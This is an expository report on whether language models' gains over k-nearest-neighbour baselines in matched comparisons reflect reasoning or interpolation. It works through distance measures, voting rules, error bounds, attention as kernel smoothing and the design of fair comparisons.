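# Language models against nearest-neighbour baselines: does the gain show reasoning or interpolation from retrieved examples?

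## The comparison and the question it is meant to settle

A k-nearest-neighbour predictor (kNN) answers a question about a new case by finding the k most similar cases in its records and taking a vote or an average of their answers. Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges developed the method in 1951, and researchers still use it as a baseline for more elaborate systems. A researcher can also paste the similar cases and their answers into the prompt of a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and ask it for the answer to the new case.

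A matched comparison tests a language model and a k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) predictor on the same queries, with the same retrieved examples for each query. These examples are labelled cases picked from a larger candidate pool because they resemble the query. The gap is the language model's score minus the kNN predictor's score. A large gap can seem to show that the model reasoned about the examples, whereas kNN only averaged their labels.

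Claims of this kind already appear in applied work. In *MARD*, Riyazat, Lelo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict how two drugs interact. For each query, the model also receives five similar drug pairs with their known interactions. Its accuracy rises on drugs that seldom appear in the training data, while that of rival systems does not. The researchers offer this as evidence that "the win is reasoning, not memorisation".

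### Measuring how alike two cases are

Before any vote, a program has to turn each case into a vector, which is just a list of numbers, and measure how far apart two vectors lie. Table rows are nearly vectors already. Take a lender's records, with columns for income, age and the purpose of the loan. Wang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vote*, ran kNN and four language models on 19 public tables. They first standardised each numerical column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that incomes in the tens of thousands would not swamp ages in the tens. Their distance between two rows x and z was

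d(x, z) = √( Σⱼ (xⱼ − zⱼ)² + m )

where the sum runs over the numerical columns and m is the number of categorical columns, such as loan purpose, on which the two rows differ. Two applicants who are 0.3 standard deviations apart in income and 0.4 in age, and who both want a car, lie at distance √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. If one of them wants a holiday instead, the distance grows to about 1.12.

Texts need an extra step. An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text of any length into a vector of fixed length. As Baidya (2026), in *Choosing a Text Embedding Model*, describes the process, the network splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a vector for each token in the light of the tokens around it, and then pools these into one vector, often by averaging them. The usual measure of likeness between two such vectors q and x is cosine similarity:

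cos(q, x) = (q · x) / (‖q‖ ‖x‖)

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Cunningham and Delany (2020) point out in *k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers* that the measure ignores magnitude, so a long document can match a short one when the vectors are word counts.

Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, made it practical to find similar sentences in large collections. The older language model BERT had to process every pair of sentences together, so finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences took about 65 hours. Reimers and Gurevych trained a version that embeds each sentence once, which cut the search to about five seconds. Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, used these embeddings to choose the examples for their matched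 comparison on text classification.

What counts as "similar" here depends on how the embedding model was trained. Baidya notes that a model trained to place paraphrases close together will not necessarily place a question close to its correct answer. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) reports that cosine similarities between texts on one subject typically fall within a band only 0.05 to 0.10 wide, even when the texts express opposite sentiments. The eight film reviews closest to a new one may therefore share its genre but differ in sentiment, which would make a vote over them unreliable.

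### From neighbours to a prediction

*Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) compares nearest-neighbour classification to an election. In a majority vote, every known case votes for its own label, but only the votes of the k nearest cases count, and they count equally. A common refinement weights each vote by 1/d, where d is the neighbour's distance from the query, so that closer cases count for more.

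The two rules can disagree. Suppose a lender wants to know whether a new applicant will repay, and retrieves these eight past borrowers:

| Distance from the applicant | Outcome | Weight (1/d) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | defaulted | 2.5 |
| 0.50 | defaulted | 2.0 |
| 1.00 | repaid | 1.0 |
| 1.25 | repaid | 0.8 |
| 1.25 | defaulted | 0.8 |
| 2.00 | repaid | 0.5 |
| 2.00 | repaid | 0.5 |
| 2.50 | repaid | 0.4 |

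A simple majority vote predicts "repaid", five to three. With distance weights, the three defaulters total 5.3 and the five repayers 3.2, so the prediction changes to "defaulted". The label consensus, the share of neighbours with the most common label, is 5/8 under either rule because it ignores distance.

For numerical answers, kNN averages the neighbours' values instead of taking a vote. If a default counts as 1 and a repayment as 0, the plain average of the eight neighbours is 3/8, or 0.375. The weighted average is the defaulters' weight divided by the total weight, 5.3/8.5, or about 0.62. Neither average can fall outside the range of the neighbours' values, which mathematically limits what kNN can predict.

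"kNN" names a small family of rules, and a language model's gain over kNN is measured against one of them. Wang and colleagues weighted each neighbour's vote by inverse distance, except when some neighbours were at distance zero, where 1/d is undefined. In that case, only those exact matches voted. Narnoli and Surdeanu used a majority vote for their main analysis after finding that a similarity-weighted vote gave almost identical accuracy. Researchers must also choose k. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared kNN with language models on political texts in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* They tuned k on separate development data and arrived at 8, 10 and 20 for their three datasets.

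### The same eight cases in a prompt

In-context learning is a language model's use of examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The term became standard with *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. The paper reports tests of GPT-3 with typically 10 to 100 worked examples in the prompt, with one example, and with only an instruction. The last set-up corresponds to this report's zero-example condition, in which the same model answers the same queries with no retrieved examples. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, describes the examples as a pattern that maps inputs to outputs, which the model attempts to follow.

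The prompt template that Wang and colleagues used opens with a description of the task, the column names and a key that assigns a number to each label. The lender's eight borrowers would follow, from nearest to farthest, each as a list of column names and values with a label, such as "income 41,000, age 34, purpose car, label 1". The prompt would end with the new applicant, whose label is missing, and an instruction to output only one number. The template leaves out the distances, so the model would have to infer how much closer the first borrower is than the eighth from their order and raw values.

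Software then reads the probability the model assigns to each permissible number and selects the number with the highest. In this set-up the model writes no intermediate steps, so any processing of the eight cases happens inside the network before it outputs the first token. Other studies let the model write at length before answering, and "the language model's score" can refer to either set-up.

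In their early work on in-context learning, Brown and colleagues explicitly left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises a pattern from its training. This matters for interpreting a performance gap between the model and a kNN predictor, because the kNN predictor has no such training to draw on.

### Reasoning and the senses of interpolation

Reasoning here means deriving an answer through intermediate steps, or through rules, that also hold for cases unlike those seen. A loan officer who works out that the monthly instalment exceeds the applicant's spare income is reasoning, because the same calculation works for an applicant far poorer or richer than all eight past borrowers.

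This is a working definition, and rival accounts exist. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) define reasoning more strictly, as a search in which the system chooses each step based on the previous one and stops when an intermediate result meets the goal, so neither the path nor its length is fixed in advance. They argue that final-answer accuracy measures this process poorly, because a system can reach right answers without it.

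In its narrow sense, "interpolation" means averaging the retrieved examples, as kNN does with the eight borrowers. The prediction uses only those eight cases and their distances from the query. People often use the word more broadly for anything that falls short of reasoning, which includes very different processes.

It can also refer loosely to recall, where the model gives an answer or fact stored in its weights during training. The retrieved examples may then play no part. *Molecular Déjà Vu* (2026) tested leading models for verbatim retrieval of published molecular properties and found statistically significant retrieval in 89 of the 264 cells in its main results map. The count fell to 47 with reasoning at the minimum setting. More written reasoning can evidently accompany more recall, which makes the two hard to tell apart without looking inside the model.

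A language model can also recombine learned patterns. Nwadike and colleagues illustrate this with school mathematics problems. A model trained on three problems of a certain type may have to work out the fourth. After 10,000 of them, it can solve the next by completing a pattern, which they liken to "muscle memory" and describe as interpolation. The training data need not contain a copy of the answer, but the model is still filling in between things it has seen many times. kNN can only average, whereas a language model could in principle average, recall, recombine and reason within a single answer.

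### The inference, premise by premise

Written out in full, the argument from a large gap to reasoning runs as follows.

1. Both predictors received the same examples.
2. A kNN predictor can only interpolate between those examples.
3. The language model scored much higher.
4. So the model did something beyond interpolation.
5. So the model reasoned.

Whether premise 1 holds depends partly on the experimental design, including which method receives the distances, which receives the column and label names, and whether the candidate pool contains a near-copy of the test case, a form of leakage. Premise 2 is partly mathematical, because votes and averages have known limits. Comparisons with other simple rules can show how much of a gap is due to those limits. Local regression, for example, fits a line or another simple model to the retrieved examples and uses it to predict the query's value.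 Premise 3 is empirical and has to be tested on each dataset, and the argument does not apply where the gap is zero or negative.

The step to 4 depends on where the extra accuracy comes from. Mishra and colleagues point out that a correct label can reflect the written definition of a category, the model's prior associations with the category's name, or the labelled examples. Normally all three favour the same answer, so accuracy alone doesn't show which one produced it. They therefore ran relabelling tests, changing the labels on a fixed set of retrieved texts to see whether the predictions changed to match. The zero-example condition is also relevant to this step, because it measures how well the model does with no examples to average. Checks on whether the test answers were in the training data are relevant too, because the argument requires "beyond interpolation" to exclude recall and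 recombination, and premise 2 is only about averaging.

The step from 4 to 5 requires evidence on whether the model's written steps are valid and actually produce the answer, or on whether performance holds up on cases built to differ from anything in the examples or the training data. It also raises the question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

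### Cases unlike the examples

Whether a model reasons or interpolates matters in practice when a new case is unlike the old ones. A predictor that averages similar past cases should do well where close precedents exist and get worse as they become scarce, whereas one that has learned a rule should stay accurate wherever the rule still applies.

Precedents can mislead a nearest-neighbour predictor (kNN), as a case in *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows. Predictors had to forecast the effect of changes to the way AI models are trained, before seeing the result. One query concerned Nanochat, a small language model whose standard recipe already used an optimiser called Muon (an optimiser adjusts the weights during training). The proposed change was a variant of Muon. In the records from other training set-ups, most similar changes had helped,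 so kNN predicted an improvement of 0.018 bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The change made Nanochat worse by 0.036. A language model with no past records predicted that it would be worse by 0.035. The model may have worked out that a recipe with Muon in it had little to gain from another version, or it may have known from its training data how such variants tend to turn out, and one accurate forecast isn't enough to tell which.

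The broader evidence on unfamiliar cases is mixed. Narnoli and Surdeanu found that language models beat kNN on texts when the retrieved examples had little relevance to the query, and they think the models probably fell back on knowledge stored in their weights. On tables, Wang and colleagues found that among queries whose neighbours disagreed most about the label, all four of their models did worse than kNN in the most distant fifth, by 1.6 to 9.8 percentage points. If stored knowledge explains the models' advantage on unfamiliar texts, that advantage should disappear when they lack the relevant knowledge, as may well happen with a newly synthesised drug or an untried training method.

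## Why two predictors can differ on the same examples

In a matched comparison, both predictors receive the same retrieved examples but use different information. Once it has computed distances from the query, a kNN predictor uses only the neighbours' labels and, if it weights the votes, those distances. A language model reads the cases themselves, along with the column names, the task description and the wording of the query, and it can also draw on what it learned in training.

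The distance between two examples doesn't show which has the higher value on a feature. If a past borrower has an income of 40,000, two applicants with incomes of 35,000 and 45,000 who otherwise match the borrower are equally distant from them. The borrower's label therefore counts equally towards both predictions, even though the applicant with the higher income can more easily afford the loan.

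Extra information cannot raise the lowest achievable error, because an ideal rule could ignore it. But real models can use it badly, and kNN has some information that the language model lacks. The prompts that Wang and colleagues used for tables left out the exact distances, and a model that reads retrieved texts does not see the embedding vectors used to rank them. Either predictor can therefore have the lower error, even without any difference in reasoning.

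### How close a vote can come to the best rule

Suppose for a moment that the two predictors did have the same information. A kNN predictor with k = 1 (1-NN), which copies the label of the single closest case, would still fall short of the best rule, and Thomas Cover and Peter Hart worked out by how much in 1967. Let R be the lowest error rate that any rule could achieve from the features behind the distances. R is usually above zero, because cases with identical features can turn out differently. With two classes, as the number of records grows without limit, the error of 1-NN approaches a value no higher than

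2R(1 − R)

Cover and Hart needed some smoothness conditions for their proof. Devroye (1981) showed in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* that the bound holds without them.

The derivation in Carnegie Mellon University's *k-Nearest Neighbors* (2022) takes a few lines. Suppose 90% of applicants of a certain kind repay. The best rule predicts "repaid" for all of them and is wrong 10% of the time. With unlimited records, the nearest past borrower is practically identical to the applicant, so their outcomes are like two independent draws with the same odds. 1-NN is wrong when one repays and the other defaults, which happens 18% of the time (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1). Its error can be lower when risk varies among applicants. If half are certain to repay and the other half default 20% of the time, the best rule is still wrong 10% of the time, but 1-NN's error approaches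 16%.

So a language model could beat 1-NN by eight points here just by depending less on one noisy label. 1-NN can lose at most R(1 − 2R) this way, a bound that peaks at 12.5 points when R is 25%.

Larger values of k remove most of the loss. Devroye's *On the Asymptotic Probability of Error in Nonparametric Discrimination* bounds the limiting error of a vote among k neighbours (k odd and at least 5) by R times a factor that approaches 1 as k grows. If R is 10%, the bound is about 12% for 11 neighbours and 10.4% for 101. For numerical answers, Carnegie Mellon University's notes give the limiting squared error as (1 + 1/k) times the lowest possible, which is 10% above the minimum for ten neighbours.

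With plentiful records and a sensible k, kNN predicts nearly as well as any rule that uses the same features, including a perfect reasoner. Under these conditions, a gap near zero is weak evidence about whether the model reasons. A large gap must come from too few close neighbours or from information that the features lack.

Narnoli and Surdeanu's text results include such a case. On SST-2, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative, 1-NN was right 68% of the time and the language model GPT-4o-mini was right 92% of the time when both had the same single example. That 24-point gap is about twice the largest gap that noise in one neighbour's label could produce with unlimited records. R also depends on the embeddings here. If they lose much of the sentiment, even the best rule based on them will do poorly, but this loss doesn't limit a model that reads the words.

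### When close neighbours are scarce

Candidate pools are finite, so the nearest neighbours may not be very near. The standard analysis assumes that the true answer changes gradually: moving a distance t in the space of features changes the expected answer by at most Lt, for some constant L. Mathematicians call such a function Lipschitz. Tibshirani and Wasserman (2017), in *Nonparametric Regression (and Classification)*, then split the expected squared error of a kNN average into two terms:

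(CL)² (k/n)^(2/d) + σ²/k

Here n is the number of records, d the number of features, σ² the variance of the noise in each label, and C another constant. The first term arises because the neighbours sit some way from the query, where the true answer is different. The second is the noise that remains after averaging k labels. A larger k shrinks the second term but brings in more distant cases. The best balance has k growing in proportion to n^(2/(2+d)), and the error then falls in proportion to

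n^(−2/(2+d))

This is very slow when d is large. If we set the constants to one, getting the error down to 0.1 takes 100 records with two features and a million with ten. Snapp, Psaltis and Venkatesh found a similar pattern for classification, where the error of 1-NN exceeds its limit by roughly a constant times n^(−2/d) once n is large. With ten features, it therefore takes 32 times as many records to halve the excess.

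Pleiss (2025) explains the slowness in *Lecture 11* with a thought experiment. Points are spread evenly through a ball of radius 1 with the query at the centre, and a smaller ball around the query contains the nearest tenth of them. The smaller ball has a radius of 0.32 in two dimensions, 0.79 in ten, and 0.98 in a hundred, so the nearest points are hardly nearer than the rest.

Counting features can exaggerate the problem, since real data often vary in only a few independent ways. Kpotufe (2011), in *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension*, proved that the d that matters is the effective dimension of the data around the query, however long the vectors are. Pleiss gives the example of MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, on which kNN reaches 97.3% accuracy from 60,000 training images. Because the effective dimension can differ from query to query, kNN can do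 well on some queries and badly on others with the same pool. The gap may then vary across a dataset even if the language model does equally well everywhere.

Tibshirani and Wasserman also give a lower bound showing that no method can improve on the rate n^(−2/(2+d)) for all Lipschitz functions. A predictor that does much better from the same records must be relying on more than the assumption that the function changes gradually. It might have outside knowledge, or it might correctly assume a particular shape, such as a straight line. In Pleiss's comparison, which uses a somewhat faster rate for smoother functions, linear regression halves its variance with twice the data, regardless of the number of features, while kNN with 36 features needs 1,024 times the data for the same reduction. But if the true relation is curved, linear regression will always have some error, no matter how much data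 it gets.

### Three points on a line

A small example shows how much the right assumption can improve a prediction. The retrieved examples are at x = 1, 2 and 3, with answers y = 2, 4 and 6. The query is x = 5, and the true answer is 10.

The plain kNN average is (2 + 4 + 6)/3 = 4, and it would still be 4 for a query at 50 or 500 because the neighbours would be the same. For the original query, weighting by inverse distance raises the average to about 4.5, and 1-NN gives 6. A straight line through the three points has slope 2 and passes through the origin, so it gives 10.

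Tibshirani and Wasserman treat this as boundary bias. Near the edge of the data the neighbours lie mostly on one side of the query, and their average leans that way. Edges are also common in high dimensions, where most points lie far from the centre. The remedy they describe is local linear regression, which finds the α and β that minimise

Σᵢ K(‖x − xᵢ‖/h) (yᵢ − α − β·xᵢ)²

and predicts α + β·x. K is a kernel, a function that gives less weight to more distant examples, and h sets how quickly the weight falls.

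The fitted line's prediction is a weighted sum of the neighbours' labels. If the three examples count equally in the fit, their weights at x = 5 are −7/6, 1/3 and 11/6. These add up to 1, as in an average, but the first is negative. The prediction can reach 10 because the lowest label has a negative weight and the highest counts almost twice.

A language model that answered 10 would beat kNN by a wide margin on this query, but so would a spreadsheet's trend-line function. If the true answer instead levelled off at 6 beyond x = 3, the trend line would be wrong by 4 and 1-NN would be exactly right.

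### A model that ignores its examples

A large gap can also appear when the model doesn't use the examples. Suppose a vote among ten neighbours classifies 72% of film reviews correctly. A model that learned to tell praise from complaint during training might ignore everything in the prompt except the new review and still get 92%, a gap of 20 points.

Those are the actual scores of kNN and GPT-4o-mini on SST-2 with ten examples in Narnoli and Surdeanu's experiments. GPT-4o-mini also scored 92% with one, 20 and 30 examples, as one would expect if the examples hardly mattered. The zero-example condition would directly test whether stored knowledge explains the score.

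### Splitting the gap into parts

The two examples involve quite different sources of advantage, and a real gap may mix several. A useful division has five parts.

| Part of the gap | What it adds to a plain vote | In the lender's case |
|---|---|---|
| Better similarity | More weight on the examples that matter for this query | Discounting a borrower whose loan was for a very different purpose |
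| Better aggregation | A better rule for combining the same labels and vectors | Fitting a trend to the eight outcomes |
| Use of features | Details that the vectors or distances leave out | Reading a note that the applicant has just lost a job |
| Stored knowledge | Facts and patterns from training | Applying what the model has learned elsewhere about which loans tend to fail |
| Remainder | Whatever the other four leave unexplained | Working out that the instalment exceeds the applicant's spare income |

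Any reasoning about the examples would fall in the remainder, but so would every mistake in measuring the other parts.

Researchers can estimate the parts of the gap by improving kNN one step at a time and scoring each version. Narnoli and Surdeanu's results include one such step, because they also trained logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on the same ten examples for each query. On SemEval-2019, a set of tweets annotated for offensive language, kNN scored 46%, logistic regression 56% and GPT-4o-mini 70%. Better aggregation alone therefore accounts for 10 of the 24 points between kNN and GPT-4o-mini. On SST-2, where logistic regression scored 73%, it accounts for only one of the 20 points.

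The steps always add up to the whole gap, but the size of each one depends on the order. Suppose kNN gets 28 of 100 queries wrong. Stored knowledge alone would correct 20 of these and better similarity alone would correct 12, including nine that either would correct. The separate gains sum to 32 points, but both changes together add only 23. Better similarity therefore adds 12 points if it comes first and three if it comes second.

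Parts can also depend on each other. A note that the applicant has lost a job helps a predictor only if it can both read the note and relate jobs to repayment. If each ability were tested without the other, both would seem worthless.

Switching between sources creates a further complication. Biau and Boyer, in *A note on k-NN gating in RAG*, study a simplified model of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up relevant material before answering. Their formula for the probability of an answer y to a query x is

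p(y | x) = (1 − λ(x)) p_LM(y | x) + λ(x) r(y | x)

where p_LM is the language model's own prediction, r is the share of the neighbours with label y, and λ(x) is a gate between 0 and 1. In the simplest version the gate is either fully open or fully shut. The best gate opens when the neighbours' labels predict the answer better than the model does, by more than a penalty that grows as the neighbours get farther away.

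A predictor that chooses between the model's zero-example answer and the nearest-neighbour vote only recalls or averages, yet it can beat both. Suppose the model alone is right on 80% of queries, the vote is right on 72%, and their errors are independent. Both are wrong on 0.20 × 0.28 = 5.6% of queries, so a perfect gate, which picks the right answer whenever either has it, would be right on 94.4%. An analyst who subtracted the zero-example score of 80% would have 14.4 points left to explain and might attribute them to reasoning about the examples. Real gates are imperfect, but even a mediocre one would leave some gain of this kind unexplained.

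*Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (Xu, Alon and Neubig, 2023) shows that a first guess about the source of a gain can be misleading. The system in the paper predicts the next word of a text by mixing a language model's probabilities with a vote among the 1,024 most similar passages in a store. Adding the vote cut perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 21.75 to about 19.1. The store held only the model's own training text, so new information could not explain the gain.

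Xu and colleagues then removed the store and gave the model a second, learned output layer, which took its input from a different internal layer of the network. This recovered about 55% of the gain, so much of the apparent benefit of retrieval came from combining two representations of the same text. They traced another 2.6% improvement in perplexity to using an approximate search for the nearest passages instead of an exact one. Adjusting how sharply the vote favours the closest passages improved perplexity by up to 3.7% in some versions of the system but by almost nothing in the original, so these contributions can't simply be added together either.

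### Attention as a weighted average

One of the language model's main components works much like kNN, although the division treats the two methods as quite different. Language models are transformers, which are neural networks built around an operation called attention. For each token, attention scores every token it can draw on, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the vectors attached to those tokens. It computes the weights with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

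Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context*, studied a single attention layer that receives labelled examples and a query. In its simplest form, the layer's prediction is

ŷ = Σᵢ exp(ξ x·xᵢ) yᵢ / Σᵢ exp(ξ x·xᵢ)

where ξ is a number that the layer learns. Statisticians have long used almost the same formula under the name of Nadaraya–Watson kernel regression:

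f̂(x) = Σᵢ K(‖x − xᵢ‖/h) yᵢ / Σᵢ K(‖x − xᵢ‖/h)

For vectors of length 1, the squared distance ‖x − xᵢ‖² equals 2 − 2x·xᵢ. If K is the bell-shaped Gaussian kernel and h² = 1/ξ, the two formulas are identical. Attention of this kind is kernel smoothing, a vote over all the examples that gives closer ones more weight.

The larger ξ is, the more the vote depends on the examples closest to the query. Suppose three examples have similarities to the query of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. With ξ = 1 their weights are 0.39, 0.35 and 0.26, close to a plain average. With ξ = 10 they are 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, and with ξ = 50 the first example has over 99% of the weight, so the layer is effectively a 1-NN predictor. Li and colleagues proved that ordinary training can produce this behaviour from a suitable starting point, and that it largely carries over to data unlike the training data as long as the vectors still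 have length 1.

A full language model applies attention to tokens, many of which make up a single example, and passes the results through dozens of further layers that can transform them in other ways. How closely complete models behave like kNN therefore has to be measured, though Narnoli and Surdeanu found that their models' answers agreed slightly more with kNN than with logistic regression.

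### What transformers can compute from examples

A single transformer layer can copy the nearest neighbour's label more easily than it can take a vote among several neighbours. Wu and Cao (2026), in *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction...*, proved that a one-layer transformer cannot take this vote in one pass when k is odd and at least 3. For any choice of parameters, some set of clearly separated examples will make it give the wrong majority label. Softmax weights can single out the closest example, but they cannot select the closest three and weight them equally.

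The same layer succeeds if it can produce k − 1 intermediate outputs before the final one. It selects the nearest example, masks it so that it cannot be chosen again, selects the next, and keeps a running total of the labels. Wu and Cao also showed that training can produce this procedure in a simplified setting. Their intermediate outputs are vectors, whereas a chatbot writes its steps in words, but the result suggests that a model that works through its examples one by one before answering may only be adding up the labels of the nearest ones.

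Transformers can also do more than vote. Bai and colleagues, cited in Wu and Cao's survey, constructed transformers that perform several kinds of regression on the examples in a prompt. Akyürek and colleagues, cited in Narnoli and Surdeanu's survey, proved that transformers can fit linear models by gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections used to train neural networks.

The three points on a line show how attention could do this. Start with the model y = wx and w = 0. One step of gradient descent on the squared error adds η Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ to w, where η is the size of the step. The sum is 1×2 + 2×4 + 3×6 = 28, and with η = 1/14 the new w is exactly 2. The prediction for the query is then

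ŷ = w·x = Σᵢ (η xᵢ·x) yᵢ

This is again a sum of the labels, weighted by each example's similarity to the query. Attention without the softmax computes the same sum. The weights are 5/14, 10/14 and 15/14, which add up to more than 2, so the prediction can reach 10.

Researchers disagree about whether trained language models do this. Narnoli and Surdeanu cite Fu and colleagues, who found that transformers behave more like Newton's method, which converges much faster than gradient descent. They also cite Deutch and colleagues, who found faults in the measures and baselines behind one influential comparison of in-context learning with gradient descent, and Shen and colleagues, who pointed out that the hand-built weights in such proofs have properties unlike those of models in practice. The proofs establish what a transformer could do. They still weaken the case that a gap shows reasoning, because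 a language model could answer 10 by running a regression internally, without recalling anything or writing out any steps.

### Answers outside the range of the labels

One firm conclusion is available from the mathematics of averages. If the weights w₁, …, w_k are zero or positive and add up to 1, then

min yᵢ ≤ Σᵢ wᵢyᵢ ≤ max yᵢ

A nearest-neighbour predictor that averages labels cannot predict a value above the largest retrieved label, whatever similarity measure or k it uses and however it weights closer examples. The same limit applies to a single softmax attention layer that averages the labels directly. If the retrieved labels are 2, 4 and 6, their average cannot exceed 6, so a model that correctly answers 10 did not get there by averaging them.

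The equivalent limit in classification is that a vote cannot return a label that none of the neighbours has. In the system that Xu and colleagues studied, the vote on its own gave zero probability to any word that did not follow one of the retrieved passages. Those words always included some of the correct ones, so the vote's perplexity was infinite.

A single correct answer outside the retrieved labels could be luck. If all eight retrieved borrowers repaid, a model that sometimes predicts "defaulted" at random will occasionally be right. With numerical answers, noise can push the true value just above the highest retrieved label, so a correct prediction there is weak evidence. Showing that a model does more than interpolate requires many correct answers well outside the range of the retrieved labels.

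Even then, the gain rules out only interpolation in the narrow sense of averaging over the retrieved examples. The model may have recalled the answer, averaged over other cases from its training, or fitted a line. A line that still holds at x = 5 arguably meets the working definition of reasoning, because it is a rule that extends to cases unlike those seen, but few people would say that a spreadsheet reasons when it fits a line.

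Correct answers inside the range of the examples don't show that the model averaged. For a query at x = 2.5, the y-values of the two nearest neighbours average to 5, and the line y = 2x also gives 5.

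## How to design a matched comparison

Suppose a lender with 10,000 past loans wants to know whether a language model improves on a vote over similar borrowers. A matched comparison gives every predictor the same examples, then adds simpler predictors one at a time to see how much of the gap between the model and the vote each can reproduce. This is more informative than subtracting one score from the other, which mixes all five parts of the gap.

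### Split the records and remove copies

The lender first splits the loans into a candidate pool, a development set for tuning and a test set for the final scores, and uses the same split for every predictor. In their study of tables, Wang and colleagues split the data 8:1:1, with the same mix of labels in each part. They computed each column's mean and standard deviation from the pool alone, so the test cases did not affect the scaling.

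A random split can still leave closely related records in both the training and test sets. Zhao, Voinea and Mabesoone (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of In-Context Learning Strategies for Peptide Property Prediction*, tested language models on peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. One of their datasets had measurements of the same peptide at different acidity levels, so they kept all of a peptide's measurements on one side of the split. Otherwise, a predictor could come close to the right value by looking up the same peptide.

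Findings from the same study cause a similar problem. *ExAtlas* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) predicted the results of social science experiments from earlier ones, and barred every predictor from using other findings in the same paper as the target finding. It also audited 13 apparent conflicts between findings where the prediction had still used same-paper results. In each, those results supplied 73% to 99% of the weight behind the prediction.

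Filtering out similarly worded examples doesn't solve this. Mishra and colleagues removed exact duplicates from their political texts, then removed every example with a cosine similarity to the query of 0.85 or more. That changed F1, a score from 0 to 1 explained below, by at most 0.008. When they excluded all sentences from the query's own party manifesto, the F1 of the language model Mistral-7B fell from 0.55 to 0.48. A researcher who has already coded half a manifesto by hand could legitimately use those sentences to code the other half, but the higher score is weak evidence of how well the model would code manifestos from new parties.

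Near-copies of a test item among the retrieved examples can widen or narrow the gap between the language model and the baseline. A 1-NN predictor benefits fully from a near-copy, but in an unweighted vote among eight neighbours, the other seven can outvote it. A language model that repeats the near-copy's label would then gain an advantage over the vote without reasoning.

### Retrieve once for each query

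The lender next retrieves each test applicant's neighbours, saves their identifiers, labels and distances to a file, and makes every predictor use that file. Several published comparisons don't match the inputs this closely. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang and colleagues let the language model read up to 536 past experiments, while kNN predicted from at most ten of them. This is a fair test of which method makes better use of an archive, but some of the gap may come from the records kNN didn't use. Bao and colleagues' kNN predictor averaged nine neighbours, while their language model received up to 20 experiments selected by a different rule.

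A comparison is also unmatched if the language model receives inputs that the baseline does not. The prompt in *Make Still Further Progress* (2025) lists a case's neighbours alongside other trained models' predictions, so the language model could do well by copying the best of those predictions. Ibrahim and Salama (2026), in *ACTS A multi-tier benchmark evaluating LLM cipher identification under controlled blind conditions*, warn that the gap they measured between language models and a conventional classifier includes the effects of differences in input format and training.

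Each prompt should contain one query. A model that sees the whole test set at once can compare the queries with each other, which kNN cannot do. Zhao and colleagues tried both arrangements and used single queries for their main results.

### Choices that favour one predictor

A weighted kNN vote uses the distances to the neighbours, so it has an advantage over a language model if the prompt leaves them out, as Wang and colleagues did for tables. The advantage is largest when one neighbour is far closer than the rest. Adding the distances to the prompt removes this advantage. Running the model with and without the distances is useful because the difference shows how much they help it.

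Tuning the number of neighbours, k, for one predictor favours that predictor. Mishra and colleagues chose k by Mistral-7B's score on the development set and then gave kNN the same k, although kNN might have done better with fewer neighbours. In their work on research forecasts, Wang and colleagues instead tuned k for kNN. Within each research setting, they predicted every past record from the others and kept whichever k out of 1, 3, 5 and 10 gave the smallest error.

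A fair compromise is to retrieve, say, 20 cases and tune how many of them vote in kNN. The language model can also ignore the farther ones. Tuning the metric is harder to match, because a new metric brings in new neighbours, which the language model must then receive too. If everything is tuned separately for each predictor, the experiment compares two finished systems and no longer isolates what each does with the same cases.

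Answer format also matters, since kNN always returns a valid label. When Mishra and colleagues gave Mistral-7B examples but no list of permitted labels, 16% of its answers on the manifesto test set contained no valid label. Restricting the model to valid labels hardly changed its F1, so it had lost few correct answers to formatting there, though it might lose more on another task.

### Choose the measure before seeing the scores

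Accuracy, the share of correct answers, can look impressive when one label is common. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants default, and a predictor flags 16 as likely defaulters, 12 of them correctly. Its accuracy is 88%, but a rule that always answered "repaid" would reach 80%.

F1 combines two other quantities. Precision is the share of flagged applicants who do default (12/16 = 0.75), and recall is the share of defaulters that the predictor flags (12/20 = 0.60). Then

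F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which is 0.67 here. The same calculation for "repaid" gives 0.93. Macro-F1 is the plain average over labels, 0.80, and weighted F1 counts each label by its frequency, which gives 0.87. The two can point in opposite directions. On news reports of US protests, Mishra and colleagues found that adding retrieved examples to written definitions raised Mistral-7B's weighted F1 on the development set from 0.64 to 0.69 but lowered its macro-F1 from 0.38 to 0.34.

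AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a predictor's scores rank the cases. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen repayer, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Plain kNN with eight neighbours has only nine possible scores, from 0/8 to 8/8, so it produces many ties. A language model's probabilities vary more finely, which can give it a higher AUROC even if the two predictors make equally good yes-or-no decisions. A weighted vote produces fewer ties than plain kNN, so it is a fairer baseline on this measure.

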